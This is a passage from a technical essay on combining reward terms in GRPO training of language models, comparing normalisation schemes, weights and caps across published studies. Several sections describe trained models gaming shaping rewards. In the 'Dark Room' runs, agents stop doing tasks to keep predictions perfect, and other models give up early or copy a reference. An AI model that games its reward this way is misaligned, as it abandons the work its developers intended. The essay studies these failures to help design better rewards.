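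*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows in general form that separate normalisation can also split ties between outputs with the same total. Suppose two of four outputs have only the right format, a third has only the right answer, and the fourth has neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. With each term normalised separately, the output with the right answer gets 0.73 and the two with the right format get 0.42 each, because fewer outputs got the answer right than the format. Ties remain when one term is 1 exactly where the other is 0, because their normalised values cancel. This happens in a three-output case, with one term 1, 1, 0 and the other 0, 0, 1, that Liu and colleagues give as an example of a signal that GDPO preserves.

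Their first experiment trained models to call software tools. A format term paid 1 for the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness term ran from −3 to 3 and compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the right ones. They trained each version five times and report averages on a public benchmark. For Qwen2.5-1.5B these were:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
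|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Leaving out the standard deviation σ also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model failed to learn the format in all five runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The balance between the terms within a group can't explain the failure, because dividing by σ doesn't change that balance. It does change the balance between groups. Without the division, a group split evenly between correctness scores of −3 and 3 has advantages of −3 and 3, while a group that ties on correctness and splits evenly on format has advantages of only −0.5 and 0.5. With the division, both groups have advantages of −1 and 1. Leaving out σ therefore makes the format advantages a sixth as large as the correctness advantages, which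 may be why the model never learned the format.

### Results from other teams

Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Study | Task | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5B | 30.18 | 32.81 |
| | | 3B | 39.20 | 40.87 |
| He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW* | Tool calling | 1.5B | 32.55 | 33.82 |
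| | | 3B | 36.27 | 35.58 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding | 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| | | 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| | | 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 |
| | | 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 |

In a study by He and colleagues, which used the same two terms as Liu and colleagues and a newer version of the benchmark, GDPO did worse than GRPO on the 3B model. The coding study is closer to the bug-repair example. Its reward has seven terms, including 0.60 for passing all the tests and 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution. GDPO scored about the same as GRPO on the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher on the largest.

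Hu and colleagues' own method did better than both at every model size, scoring 51.49 on the 7B model. It keeps the designer's weighted sum and changes only its divisor, using the correlations between terms instead of their covariances. All outputs in a group share that divisor, so the method can't change how they rank or which term has the most influence within the group. It only changes how much one group counts relative to another. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to balancing the terms may therefore come from balancing the groups.

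Two studies on other tasks support separate normalisation. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2% over GRPO. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained models that generate several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and another for speed. Normalising the two rewards separately left fewer near-ties between outputs and made training steadier.

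### What normalisation throws away

A difference in scale is sometimes deliberate. A designer may reward a safe answer with 1 and tidy punctuation with 0.01, and normalising the two terms separately gives them the same influence. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids separate normalisation for this reason. Its method centres each component and then divides them all by the same number, which preserves their ratios. Ichihara and colleagues also accept that equal influence can be wrong when one goal matters more or one score is less reliable.

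The usual answer, which Liu and colleagues adopt, is to apply weights after normalising:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_KA_K

where each Aᵢ is a normalised term. Weights applied earlier have no effect, because the normalisation divides them out again. A designer who switches to GDPO and leaves the weights inside the reward functions has, in effect, set them all to 1.

Even when applied in the right place, a weight now sets how much one standard deviation in the current group counts, so the effect of the same raw difference changes from group to group. For a pass-or-fail term, the gap between passing and failing becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs that pass. The gap is 2.0 if half the outputs pass and 4.1 if one in sixteen does, so rare successes count for more, which is often desirable. For similarity, a difference of 0.1 between two patches becomes 0.34 in the bug-repair group,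 where the standard deviation is 0.29, but 3.4 in a group of nearly identical patches with a standard deviation of 0.029.

Terms that conflict can cancel out. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with two reward terms, a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a term that rewards staying close to the length of a reference. With plain GRPO, Qwen's reward-model score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 and its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, so training hardly improved either one. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both terms matter.

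### Nearly constant terms

Once a model has mastered a term, such as correct format, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Normalising each term separately enlarges these differences to the same scale as those on other terms. In an example from He and colleagues, four outputs differ by at most 0.05 either way from the average on a mastered term, and one output succeeds on a term that the model is still learning. After normalisation, the 0.05 becomes 1.41 and the success scores 1.73. If the successful output is at −0.05 on the mastered term, its total is 1.73 − 1.41, or 0.32. A failed output at +0.05 gets −0.58 + 1.41, or 0.84, and ranks first. GRPO would have ranked the successful output above the failed one.

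Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues also rely on it to stabilise terms that barely vary, but this works only when the variation is tiny. The constant in Ichihara and colleagues' published code is 0.0001, far below the standard deviation of 0.035 in this example, so the noise stays at 1.41.

He and colleagues instead weight each term by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, measured over the whole batch. A term whose scores are all close to 1 gets little weight. Adding this to GDPO raised the 3B tool-calling model's accuracy from 35.58% to 36.62%, slightly above plain GRPO's 36.27%, and the 1.5B model's by 0.2 points. But a term can also stop varying when the model is stuck, and the method doesn't distinguish the two cases. In their GRPO run, the correctness score levelled off after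 about 25 to 30 steps, long before format did, so their rule would shift weight from correctness to format even though the finished models got only about a third of the benchmark right.

A simpler option is a fixed scale. Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each score once, on older translation data, and used those numbers throughout training. The reward hacking disappeared with this method too, and MO-GRPO performed only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. A fixed scale also keeps small differences small. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.3, the 0.05 in the example above becomes 0.17 instead of 1.41. However, the method needs a calibration run, and scores spread differently on different kinds of text.

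### Verma's failed runs

A chapter of Verma's book describes how normalising each reward term separately failed in four successive versions. The 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Its reward had five terms: word overlap with the correct answer, grounding in the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma also calls the method GDPO, short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and warns against confusing it with Nvidia's GDPO. Both methods centre on normalising each term within the group before combining them.

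| Run | Version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five terms, normalised separately | Failed |
| G2 | Terms for search strategy | Unstable, crashed |
| G3 | Strategy terms, paid conditionally | Out of memory at about step 213, no learning |
| G4 | Terms based on added benefit within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them matched an earlier version that added the terms into one reward before normalising. Verma gives two reasons. First, a model that searches well grounds its answers better but also incurs higher costs, so the terms partly cancel. Second, normalisation removes the priority that correctness should have. This second reason follows from the formula for independent terms. With five terms, correctness supplies only 20% of the variance and the other four supply 80%.

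These runs are a weak test of Nvidia's method because G1 has no measured best score, G3 ran out of memory, and the versions differ in more than one respect. The successful version also had a gate, which counted the other terms only when the answer was right, and an extra method for keeping the model's outputs varied. The runs are still a useful warning for rewards with one outcome term and several shaping terms. Verma advises designers to make sure correctness takes priority before normalising the other terms.

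### The four patches on a common scale

The bug-repair group has one outcome term and one shaping term. Normalising them separately gives these values, before any rescaling over the batch:

| Patch | Tests | Similarity | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | 1.73 | −1.36 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| B (fails) | −0.58 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| C (fails) | −0.58 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
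| D (fails) | −0.58 | −0.51 | −1.09 | −0.54 |

B still ranks first. Applying the original weights after normalising makes the result worse than before, because A's advantage turns negative and training would make the only working fix less likely. Before weighting, the test result had a wider spread than similarity, 0.43 against 0.29. Normalising removed that difference, but similarity kept its larger weight.

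Rescaling would not fix the main problem in this group, because similarity ranks the patches badly on any scale. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, repairing the bad term helped about as much as rescaling it. They trained Llama to translate into Chinese, using a readability score that works across languages. After plain GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for any output in the wrong language cut plain GRPO's failures to 1.2% and raised its win rate against the untrained model from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it.

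## Lowering the weight of the dominant term

If similarity decides too much of the reward, giving it a smaller weight works in groups that contain both passing and failing patches. Under GRPO, this has almost no effect in groups where every patch fails, because group normalisation cancels the weight.

### Weights that rank a pass above a fail

Write the reward as w_T × T + w_S × S. A failing patch outranks a passing one when

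w_S × (S of the failing patch − S of the passing patch) > w_T

S lies between 0 and 1, so the difference in brackets can't exceed 1. A passing patch therefore always ranks first if w_T is larger than w_S, which means w_S is below 0.5 when the two weights add up to 1. Among the four patches, the largest difference is 0.75, between B and A, so B ranks first only if w_S is above 0.57.

| Weights (tests, similarity) | A (passes) | B (fails) | C (fails) | D (fails) |
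|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.18 | −1.66 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.37 | −0.18 | −1.47 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.69 | −0.29 | −0.48 | −0.92 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.73 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.65 |

The table gives each patch's advantage. With equal weights, patch A ranks first, but patch B still scores above the group's mean, so training makes B more likely too. B's advantage is negative only when the similarity weight is below 0.42.

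The condition is stricter if T is the share of tests passed. With ten tests, one more passed test adds 0.1 × w_T. To guarantee that a patch that passes all ten outranks one that passes nine, w_T has to be more than ten times w_S.

### When every patch fails

Now replace A with a new patch E, which fails and has a similarity of 0.60. T is zero for all four patches.

| Patch | S | Reward at weight 0.6 | Reward at weight 0.006 | Advantage at either weight |
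|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.0057 | 1.31 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.0048 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.0036 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.0027 | −1.31 |

Dividing the weight by 100 changes nothing that the model learns from. To see why, let every output in a group have the same outcome reward c, and add a shaping term sᵢ with weight λ:

Rᵢ = c + λsᵢ

The group's mean is c + λs̄, where s̄ is the mean of the shaping scores, and its standard deviation is λσₛ, where σₛ is their standard deviation. So

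advantageᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation keeps the cancellation from being exact, but it matters only when the weight is tiny. With a constant of 0.000001, the similarity weight would have to fall to about 0.000005 before the advantages in the table halved. If a second shaping term also varies within the group, the weights set the balance between the two terms but not their combined strength.

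The weight also cancels when every output succeeds. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a model without reference answers by rewarding agreement with its own most common answer. They added a term of at most 0.05 in either direction that favored certain patterns of confidence in the reasoning, so an agreeing answer always outranked a disagreeing one. When all the answers agreed, this small term still produced full-sized advantages. It did no visible harm, and one version raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 2 percentage points.

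If a model fixes a bug with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that probability is 85% at a pass rate of 2%, 17% at 20% and 0.4% at 50%. As the model improves, fewer groups fail completely, so similarity loses influence even if its weight stays the same. But if learning from similarity lowers the pass rate, more groups fail completely and similarity gains influence.

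### The Dark Room experiments

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, produced this kind of spiral in agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An episode lasts up to 50 steps and pays 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The added reward was

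λ × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one)

with λ at 0.1. Over an episode these rewards add up to at most 0.1, which is tiny next to 10. The formula looks like potential-based shaping, but here the potential depends on the agent's own predictions, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4% by step 25, began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended the same way, with perfect predictions, episodes that ran to the time limit and no completed tasks. The agents had learned to stay where nothing surprising happens. A collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't retreat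 to a dark room.

Wang then varied the coefficient and the normalisation in the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard GRPO | 49.5% |
| λ = 0.1 | Standard GRPO | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.03 | Standard GRPO | 0.0% |
| λ = 0.01 | Standard GRPO | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | Standard GRPO, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | No division by σ | 51.6% |
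| None | No division by σ | 52.6% |

At all three coefficients, advantages in all-fail groups reached a magnitude of about 7 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Removing the division restored success to the baseline, but the last two rows show that the prediction reward did not improve the final result. On a larger test of 140 games, the run with the prediction reward and no division scored 52.9%, and the run without either scored 57.9%.

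The study comprises 74 training runs, with predictions that Wang registered in advance. Many of the runs tested other uses of the same signal. Eleven runs kept this prediction reward throughout and left the division by σ unmodified, and all eleven collapsed. In a synthetic environment, the model hardly ever succeeded from the start, so it had almost no performance to lose. PPO and two other algorithms that don't divide by a group's own standard deviation avoided the collapse.

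Results from WebShop, one of the two further environments, suggest that the danger extends beyond all-fail groups. WebShop is a simulated online shop that gives partial credit between 0 and 1, so groups rarely tie on the outcome. The prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%.

Wang worked alone, used small Qwen3 models and a quarter of the usual training budget, and ran most settings only once. The software also computed the mean and standard deviation over every step of the four episodes in a group, up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. Four patches with one reward each could not produce an advantage of 7, so the pressure on any single patch would be weaker than in these runs.

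A penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions complicates the coefficient sweep. At λ = 0.01, this penalty may have outweighed the prediction reward inside failed groups, in which case the advantages would be independent of λ for a different reason. Runs with the same penalty but no prediction reward stayed healthy, which is stronger evidence against the prediction reward than the sweep.

### Removing the division by σ

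Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same failure in a setting closer to bug repair, with five answers per prompt and one reward for each answer. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 40 steps, starting from about 71.5% accuracy. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times a length score between 0 and 1, so the shortest wrong answer scored higher than the other wrong answers.

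| λ | Standard GRPO | Ignoring groups that all pass or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 73.6% |

Under standard GRPO, the model learned to give up quickly, and at λ = 0.5 its answers shrank to a single token. Removing the division at λ = 0.3 kept accuracy at 71.8%. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy ended at 0% with standard GRPO and at 67.5% without the division. Most of these results come from single runs.

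Ignoring all-fail groups works only if the filter is based on the outcome. When Yu instead filtered out groups with identical total rewards, accuracy ended at 4.0%, because small differences in length kept the failed groups in training. The risk also depends on the task. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved 91.3% of the school problems, and at most one group in 32 failed completely. A designer can measure the share of all-fail groups before adding a shaping term.

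Two other shaping terms, one that favoured longer answers and one that rewarded correct format, caused no collapse in one 40-step run each. Yu suggests that a shortcut is most destructive when it removes the answer, as cutting the answer short does and padding it does not. By that reasoning, a similarity term that teaches the model to return a file unchanged is also dangerous, because the model then omits the repair.

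Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, report a collapse at a weight of only 0.01 on the length of wrong answers. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and larger weights did similar damage. This evidence is less clear because one of their two runs with a weight of zero also collapsed. In addition, their printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, but they assume in their explanation that shorter ones score better.

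Without the division, weights matter again in the bug-repair example. In the all-fail group, B's advantage is 0.15 when the similarity weight is 0.6 and 0.0015 when it is 0.006. With the lower similarity weight and a test weight of 0.4, A's advantage in the group with a passing patch is about 0.30, 200 times B's advantage in the all-fail group. However, Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so small advantages could still add up to substantial changes in the model if nearly every group fails for a long time.

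The same change had the opposite result for Liu and colleagues, whose tool-calling model never learned the required format without the division. The smaller term served a different purpose in the two sets of runs. In Wang's it was a prediction reward that the model could do without, but in the tool-calling runs it rewarded the format, which was part of the task. A bug-repair reward might include both kinds of term, such as a dispensable similarity score and a check for the format a patch needs in order to apply. The designer would then have to raise the weight of the format check when removing the division.

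Another option is to keep the division and apply the weight after it, so that nothing cancels the weight. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, where they rewarded each step of a mathematical solution based on how much it changed the estimated chance of a correct answer. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy stayed within 3 points of training on the final answer alone, but at a weight of 5 it was 12.4 points lower.

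Wang similarly normalised the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution to 0.1. Neither of the two runs collapsed, but they scored 27.9% and 32.1% on the 140-game test, against 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines. Normalising the term separately still enlarges trivial differences to a fixed size. GDPO then normalises over the whole batch, so the weight would cancel again in a batch where every group failed.

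### Which shaping terms are dangerous

Wang proposes judging a shaping term by its variance within groups over training. The term is dangerous if its scores keep varying while they determine most of the advantage. A term that soon becomes constant within groups stops affecting the advantage, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also shows.

Wang tested the idea on other signals. A reward for stated confidence quickly became constant. That run matched the baseline during training but scored somewhat lower on the 140-game test. Random noise with the same variance as the prediction reward cut success to 23.4% but didn't cause total collapse. The agent couldn't learn to raise a random score, so Wang added a second condition, that the model must be able to influence the term.

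The criterion is only a rough guide. Wang expected a reward for improvements in prediction accuracy to be safe, because improvements stop once the agent has mastered the task. But accuracy kept fluctuating after it levelled off at 0.92, so the agent kept receiving the reward, and success ended at 28.1%. A reward for recalling earlier observations met both conditions for danger, yet the agent trained with it matched the baseline's final test score. Text similarity also meets both conditions, since failed patches usually differ in similarity and a model can learn to raise it.

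The study also includes an early-warning rule for this type of collapse. The alarm goes off once the model's choices have become less varied, its prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and its episodes last at least 95% of the time limit. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to 14 others. It caught all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and gave at most one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs. Less varied choices alone would be a poor warning, because successful agents' choices also become less varied. A bug-repair version would need a substitute for episode length, which single patches don't have. The share of all-fail groups could serve, since it rose to 100% in both collapsed runs where it was logged.

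### Fading a term out over time

A designer might use a high similarity weight while the model can't yet fix many bugs, then reduce it. Under standard GRPO, the same cancellation affects a gradual reduction. Wang lowered λ smoothly from 0.1 to zero over the training run. Success began its final decline at about step 57, when λ was still 0.068, and reached zero by about step 85. The agent didn't recover, even though λ was below 0.01 for the last 30 steps.

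In an all-fail group, λ has no effect on the advantages until it is almost exactly zero. By then every group was failing, so the task reward was the same for all outputs and couldn't help training recover. Removing the division after a collapse didn't help either. Wang tried this 70 steps after one agent's success first hit zero, and there were no successes in any of the 11 later checks.

A faster schedule, which cut the prediction reward to zero while success was still rising, ended at 40.1% success. When the reward reached zero, the agent still completed some tasks, so some groups contained both successes and failures and training could continue on the task reward. This was a single run, and it finished about 9 points below the baseline trained without any prediction reward. It is also hard to know in advance when to withdraw the reward, and the smallest model never had an early period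 of clear gains in which to do so.

*From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) reports a contrary result. It trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with extra rewards for the quality of their reasoning. Of several schedules for weighting these rewards, a linear reduction did worst, with exact-match accuracy 2.35 points lower on average, apparently because they faded too early. The method filters out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. In the remaining groups, the weight doesn't cancel, so a gradual schedule can work as intended.

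The pass rate is a better guide than the step count for when to fade a term. *LaGEA* (2025), a method for training robots, rewards progress only in failed episodes and reduces this reward as measured success grows. Its training algorithm has no group normalisation, so lowering the coefficient does weaken the reward's influence. In GRPO, rewarding similarity only on failed patches would change nothing in a group where every patch fails. To remove the effect of similarity there, the designer would have to set its weight to exactly zero while the model still fixes some bugs.

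### What a low weight costs

Lowering the weight enough to weaken the similarity term may slow learning on tasks where the model rarely succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a success-only reward with one that also rewarded partial progress. The success-only reward was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. It gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban, because the model almost never solved them at the start.

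Dropping all-fail groups has a similar drawback, because most groups fail completely when success is rare. Wang's filtered run lost between 23% and 77% of its samples at each step.

A low weight may do little harm when the model already succeeds fairly often. In the runs without the division, Wang's prediction reward seemed to speed up learning by about 20 steps but made no difference to the final result. Singh and colleagues found no benefit from their step reward at any weight they tried, so they lost nothing by lowering its weight.

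The effect of a fixed weight also changes as the model improves. Suppose tests and similarity both have a weight of 1, rewards are not divided by σ, and similarity keeps a standard deviation of 0.19 within groups of eight, unrelated to whether a patch passes. Similarity then supplies about 68% of the average within-group variance at a pass rate of 2%, but only 14% at 50%. Keeping its share at 20% would require a similarity weight of 0.34 at the 2% pass rate and 1.23 at 50%. At 1.23, a failing patch could again outrank a passing one. It is safer to let similarity's share shrink and to recheck it whenever the training data becomes harder.

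Some methods adjust the weights automatically. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, argues that fixed weights can't guarantee balanced progress, but warns that changing them before normalisation can make training unstable. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises an objective's weight when its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others'. That rule doesn't use a human ranking of the objectives, so it could raise the weight of a similarity score that the model is learning to exploit. Manual tuning is also unpredictable. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight of an easily satisfied length term hardly changed how often the model broke the length limit.

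## Capping what a term can pay

A cap removes only the differences in similarity above a chosen value, whereas a lower weight shrinks every difference by the same factor. With a cap, a model still earns more reward for moving from no resemblance to some resemblance to the reference, but no more for copying it more closely once the cap is reached.

### Hard and soft caps

A hard cap replaces S with the smaller of S and a limit c:

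R = w_T × T + w_S × min(S, c)

A soft cap limits a term gradually instead of cutting it off suddenly. One example is c × tanh(S / c), which stays close to S when S is small and levels off at c. With c at 0.5, it turns a similarity of 0.20 into 0.19, 0.45 into 0.36 and 0.95 into 0.48.

The table shows both kinds of cap applied to the four patches, with c set to 0.5 and the original weights of 0.4 for tests and 0.6 for similarity.

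| Patch | Reward, no cap | Reward, hard cap | Advantage, no cap | Advantage, hard cap | Advantage, soft cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| B (fails) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.96 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| C (fails) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| D (fails) | 0.27 | 0.27 | −1.66 | −0.77 | −0.95 |

With either cap, the only working fix ranks first and training discourages all three failures. Under the hard cap, patch A keeps its full reward because its similarity of 0.20 is below the limit. By contrast, the cut-off that set S to zero below 0.5 removed A's similarity reward and left B's untouched.

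The result is different when every patch fails. These are the advantages in the group where patch E replaces A:

| Patch | S | No cap | Hard cap | Soft cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.60 | −0.53 | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.45 | −1.31 | −1.73 | −1.52 |

Capping a term's reward does not cap its influence on the advantages. Under the hard cap, D's reward is only 0.03 below the others', but group normalisation turns that into a gap of 2.31 in advantage. D's advantage is −1.73, and it would be the same if D's similarity were 0.49.

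With the hard cap, the pressure to raise similarity ends once every failing patch has a similarity of at least 0.5, because all the rewards then tie and the model learns nothing more from the group. Under GRPO, a soft cap doesn't end this pressure. For four failures with similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the tanh curve shrinks the differences to about a ninth of their size, but group normalisation largely undoes this. The resulting advantages are 1.26, 0.52, −0.36 and −1.42, compared with 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 without any cap.

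To limit the influence itself, a designer can normalise similarity separately and cap the result, for example at ±0.2. In the all-fail group, B and C then get 0.2, and D and E get −0.2. In the group with a passing patch, adding these capped values to the normalised test results gives 1.53 for A, −0.38 for B and C, and −0.78 for D. This works as long as no later step normalises the sum again. It also combines well with a hard cap on S, which removes even this small effect once all the failures are above the limit.

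### The ordering rule

A cap also makes it easier to guarantee that success pays more than failure. If all shaping terms are zero or positive, the rule is that the most they can add together must be less than the value of success:

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_nc_n < w_T

Here cᵢ is the cap on shaping term i. In the bug-repair reward, 0.6 × c must be less than 0.4, so the cap must be below two thirds. At a cap of 0.5, similarity adds at most 0.30. But if the designer adds a format term worth 0.15, the shaping terms can total 0.45, although each is below 0.4 on its own. A failing patch could then score higher than a passing one that gets zero on both terms. If some terms are penalties, the designer should compare the value of success with the difference between the highest and lowest possible shaping totals.

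The rule guarantees the ranking of outputs, but not the sign of their advantages. A failing patch can rank below a passing one and still score above the group's mean. The worst case is a group of G patches in which one passes with no similarity, one fails at the cap, and the rest fail with no similarity. Keeping the failing patch at or below the mean even then requires

w_S × c ≤ w_T / (G − 1)

This means a cap of about 0.22 for a group of four and about 0.095 for a group of eight. A cap of 0.5 is enough in the example above only because the failing patches all have similar capped scores.

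Several reward designs for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, give clearly less credit for partial success than for full success. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), the execution term is 1.0 for a query that returns the right result, 0.2 for one that runs but returns something else, and 0 for one that fails to run. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) gives a proportional reward for retrieving part of the answer, a much larger reward for retrieving exactly the right answer, and a negative reward for queries that don't run.

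Under standard GRPO, this ordering doesn't limit the effect of partial credit in groups without a correct query. If one wrong query runs and the other three in its group don't, an execution reward of 0.2 gives the query that runs an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct query would get in its place.

### Reasoning-SQL

*Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei et al., 2025) trained models on text-to-SQL with six reward terms. The execution term is the outcome term and has a weight of 3. A term with a weight of 2 comes from a language model that judges wrong queries against the reference query. The other four terms have a weight of 1 each and reward a query that runs, the right choice of tables and columns, n-gram similarity to the reference query, and the required output format. The similarity term is the number of word pairs that the two queries share, divided by the number that occur in either.

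Pourreza and colleagues state that they chose the weights so that no incorrect query could earn more than a correct one. The shaping terms add up to 6, twice the value of success, but the ordering rule still holds because their pseudo-code gives every correct query full marks on the judge term without consulting the judge. A correct query also runs, so it earns at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A wrong query can earn at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. The two would tie only if the wrong query had perfect partial scores and the correct one scored zero on the remaining three terms.

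Suppose one query nearly copies the reference but is wrong, and another is correct but looks quite different:

| Term | Near-copy, wrong | Different, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result (weight 3) | 0 | 3.0 |
| Judge (weight 2) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Runs without error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tables and columns | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| N-gram similarity | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Format | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.7 | 7.6 |

Without the automatic marks from the judge term, the correct query would score 5.6 and rank below the wrong one. The guarantee also depends on the judge's scale. The pseudo-code uses scores from 0 to 1, but the judge's prompt specifies a score from 0 to 2. If the training program used that score without halving it, a wrong query could score up to 8. To check the ordering rule, a designer therefore has to look at the range of each score in the code as well as the weights.

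In Pourreza and colleagues' experiments, the partial rewards helped slightly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and tested it on the development set of BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions. Each row of the table below the execution-only reward adds a term to the row above it:

| Reward | N-gram similarity | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.09% | 58.73% |
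| Execution only | 57.62% | 62.32% |
| + runs without error | 58.34% | 62.84% |
| + tables and columns | 58.34% | 63.10% |
| + n-gram similarity | 62.26% | 63.75% |
| + judge | 61.18% | 64.01% |

Adding the n-gram term raised similarity by 3.92 points and accuracy by 0.65 points, or about ten questions. The accuracy gain is small enough that it could be chance, but accuracy didn't fall as the model learned to match the reference more closely. All the shaping terms together added 1.69 points of accuracy, or 26 questions.

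These terms may have been safer in this setup than they would be in bug repair, for two reasons. The untrained model answered 59% of the questions correctly, so groups without any correct query were probably uncommon. And the pseudo-code subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't enlarge small differences between failures.

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Blindness* that such partial rewards add little information. They measure how well a reward detects a type of error by the difference in average reward between queries with and without that error. They estimate that a composite reward like the one in *Reasoning-SQL* raises this difference from 0.31 to 0.34 for errors in joining tables, and from 0.35 to 0.48 for errors in choosing tables and columns. Two joins can differ by only a few tokens, so n-gram similarity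 hardly separates the right one from the wrong one. These estimates are rough because they come from the error statistics of four systems that used only prompting, not reinforcement learning. They also report that another text-to-SQL model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, was deliberately trained without shaping terms because these made training unstable.

### A sigmoid for scores without a maximum

Text similarity can't exceed 1, but the score from a reward model has no maximum. A reward model is a language model that developers train on human choices between pairs of answers. In the usual setup, called the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

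P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The scores keep rising long after the preference is clear. An answer that people prefer to a fixed reference answer 99% of the time scores 4.6 points above the reference, and one they prefer 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 points above it. A model trained on the raw score gets the extra 2.3 points for an improvement that people would hardly notice and that the reward model may not be able to judge reliably.

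Preference as Reward, or PAR, comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in November 2026. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each prompt, PAR samples an answer from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, subtracts that answer's score r_ref, and applies the sigmoid:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

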